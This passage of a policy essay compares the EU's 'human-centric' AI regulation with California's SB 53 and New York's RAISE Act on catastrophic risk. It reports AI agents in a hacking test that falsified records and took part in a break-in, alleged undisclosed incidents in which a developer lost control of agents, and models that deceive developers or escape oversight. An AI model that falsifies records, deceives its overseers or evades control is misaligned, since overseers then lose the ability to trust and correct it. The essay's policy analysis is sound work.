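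The political argument is more persuasive. The Council could add rules for general-purpose models in 2022 because a broad AI law was already under negotiation. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so a separate law on frontier models, proposed after ChatGPT appeared, might only now be starting to apply. The Act also brought a regulator and a system of fines. In 2021, a law to protect workers, patients and consumers had obvious supporters, whereas many politicians would have found a law against rogue AI eccentric.

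Research on public messages offers some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that communication about existential risk had not led to sustained public mobilisation. Public concern rose more when messages were about harms closer to people's lives, such as unemployment, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or want stronger AI policy, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work. Their result is also about harms close to home, not the phrase "human-centric AI", which probably moves very few people.

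#### Safety researchers in the standards committees

The framing may also have given safety researchers a way into European institutions. For example, James Gealy is head of standardisation at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing risks from advanced AI. He is also co-project leader of the European risk management standard, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He edits an international technical specification on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models and leads preliminary work on a standard for the safety of AI models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

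ETUC reported that SaferAI's representatives attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations. This position is useful because national bodies cast the votes. A safety researcher who helps lead a draft can insist on methods common in other dangerous industries, such as deciding what risk is acceptable before seeing the test results. The risk management draft already requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk.

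But JTC 21 is the wrong committee for addressing most catastrophic risks. Hallensleben described its harmonised standards as "currently distinct" from the Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models. He also listed attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through standards as one of the risks to the work. A researcher who tried to add tests for loss of control to the hiring rules might face that objection.

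*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, concluded that existing standards "were not designed with frontier AI in mind" and change too slowly. It recommended combining their systematic methods with the newer ideas in developers' safety frameworks. If standards bodies follow this advice, experience in JTC 21 could be useful later, especially if the Commission requests a standard for Article 55.

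Another risk is that outsiders adopt the habits of the institution they join. Gealy is a co-author of the April 2026 paper on agents by Nannini and colleagues, which has a footnote placing systems that change their own goals or intended domain without outside control in "the domain of science fiction". This sounds like the view of the majority of the expert group in 2019. But one footnote is weak evidence, because it only clarifies a technical term, and the paper treats the possibility that agents will learn to avoid oversight as a serious danger.

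Safety researchers have more direct influence elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher known for his work on existential risk, chairs the Commission's scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk. On 16 November 2026, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. One would expect a regulator worried about catastrophe to follow these subjects, though advisers can't require it to act.

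### Comparison with California and New York

If the human-centric framing weakens protection against catastrophe, laws written specifically about catastrophe should protect against it better. California and New York have such laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and the state amended it in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Neither law deals with biased hiring. The EU column in the table combines the AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice.

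| | EU | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Harm covered | Large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed type | Same as California |
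| Main duty | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and secure it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same, with a more detailed framework |
| Outside testing | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Framework must describe the company's approach; no set minimum | Same as California |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Framework must cover them; risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
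| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who enforces it? | The AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general and an office in the financial regulator |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | None in the law | No general recall power, but large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state |
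| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU rules are stricter on most points. The model in the earlier example, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would be covered in the EU but not in either state. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. Only the EU regulator has a general power to order a dangerous model off the market.

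The state laws make a company's own policy legally binding. A large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, but it also decides how demanding that framework is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California at least forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

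California and New York have a clear advantage on internal models. Developers there must explain how they manage the risk that a model used only by their own staff will get around oversight. European lawyers still disagree on this subject. This supports critics of the EU approach, but the problem comes more from the Act's basis in product safety law than from the phrase "human-centric". Legislators who wanted to protect people could have covered the development stage, as the 2019 guidelines did.

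#### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

The July 2026 break-in shows a weakness in defining danger by the number of victims. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control or theft of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody has suggested that the break-in reached that threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

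One other category might apply. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, but the agents were in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so the company could have argued that this category didn't apply.

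The EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt, so it is better suited to catching warning signs. Its weakness is the dispute over whether the duties apply to unreleased models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. The reported claims rest on much older kinds of law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means interference with rights the community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

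The lawsuit may still involve SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers many kinds of unlawful business practices. That law's penalties are only $2,500 per violation, but Bonta is also asking the court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged conduct, remedies that SB 53 doesn't provide. OpenAI told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. So far, California has relied at least partly on general rules about honest business, even though it has a law specifically on catastrophic risk.

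### The case that the framing mattered little

The phrase "human-centric AI" has been in EU policy since 2018, while the treatment of catastrophic risk has gone from a deleted section in 2019 to binding duties for the most capable models. The phrase can't explain that change on its own, because it stayed the same throughout. Advances in capabilities are a better explanation, because language models had become too general for a law based on specific uses.

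California imposed similar duties without calling AI human-centric. Its legislators wrote about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and required safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. Leading developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, as the Legislature noted in its findings, so both governments could turn an existing industry practice into law.

Opponents also weakened laws in the EU and California. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models shortly before the EU's final compromise. In California, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

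Much the same happened in New York. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with legislators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to California's, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Clarity was part of Hochul's objection and is a fair concern in any law with fines, but lowering the penalties doesn't make the duties clearer.

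This third account most convincingly explains why the EU added rules for frontier models when it did, but it is less good at explaining what those rules contain. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and harm to society, and its negotiators fought over how much of this the Code should cover. The California and New York laws measure harm in casualties and dollars. The EU's long-standing concern with rights probably accounts for some of that difference, so the framing seems to have had more effect on which harms the law covers than on whether it covers catastrophe at all.

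The comparison can't settle the matter, because the EU and the two states also differ in their legal traditions and in how much their economies depend on AI developers. California, home to many of the largest developers, had more to lose from a strict law. Records of the private negotiations would be better evidence, particularly if they showed a government accepting or rejecting a safety measure based on whether it fit the human-centric approach.

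### Agreement without shared reasons

The policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for the two camps to cooperate without first deciding whose concern matters more. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people who disagree about principles agree on a particular rule and leave the deeper argument for later. They thought this made sense when the disagreement was unlikely to end soon and the practical problem was urgent.

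Stix and Maas give the example of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. A person worried about present harms might support a rule restricting publication because criminals could use a new language model for fraud. Someone worried about the distant future might support the same rule because it would get researchers used to withholding dangerous work before AI becomes far more powerful. Stix and Maas also suggested cooperation on military AI, disinformation and systems that manipulate people.

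They feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. As a warning, they described nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of the field. Their more hopeful example was the group of scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Their third example was the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. These cases are suggestive, but three examples can't show that unity caused the successes, and governments had their own reasons to sign an arms treaty.

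The campaign for the EU's general-purpose rules came close to what Stix and Maas proposed. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute had different priorities, but both wanted duties for the developers of foundation models. Such duties could address the dangers that concerned each group, so the two didn't need to agree on which was worse.

Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be brittle. This one had postponed the choice of which risks must be assessed, and it came under strain when the Code's drafters had to make that choice for every signatory. The four risks they made mandatory suited people worried about catastrophe, but some of the Act's negotiators protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional.

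Stix and Maas gave another warning that applies closely to "human-centric AI". In a badly made agreement, the parties may settle on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, instead of a policy such as certification with specified safety tests. Everyone can then claim to agree without having to do anything. They considered this the worst outcome because it hides the disagreement without producing a useful rule.

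Records that an AI agent can't alter would be a better thing for the two camps to agree on. A rejected applicant could use them to show that no recruiter had looked at the application, and investigators could use them to reconstruct an escape from a test environment. The camps would still have to compete for the inspectors who read those records, because a shared rule wouldn't settle whether an agency with a few dozen specialists should spend next month on a hiring agent or on a model that has learned to break into networks.
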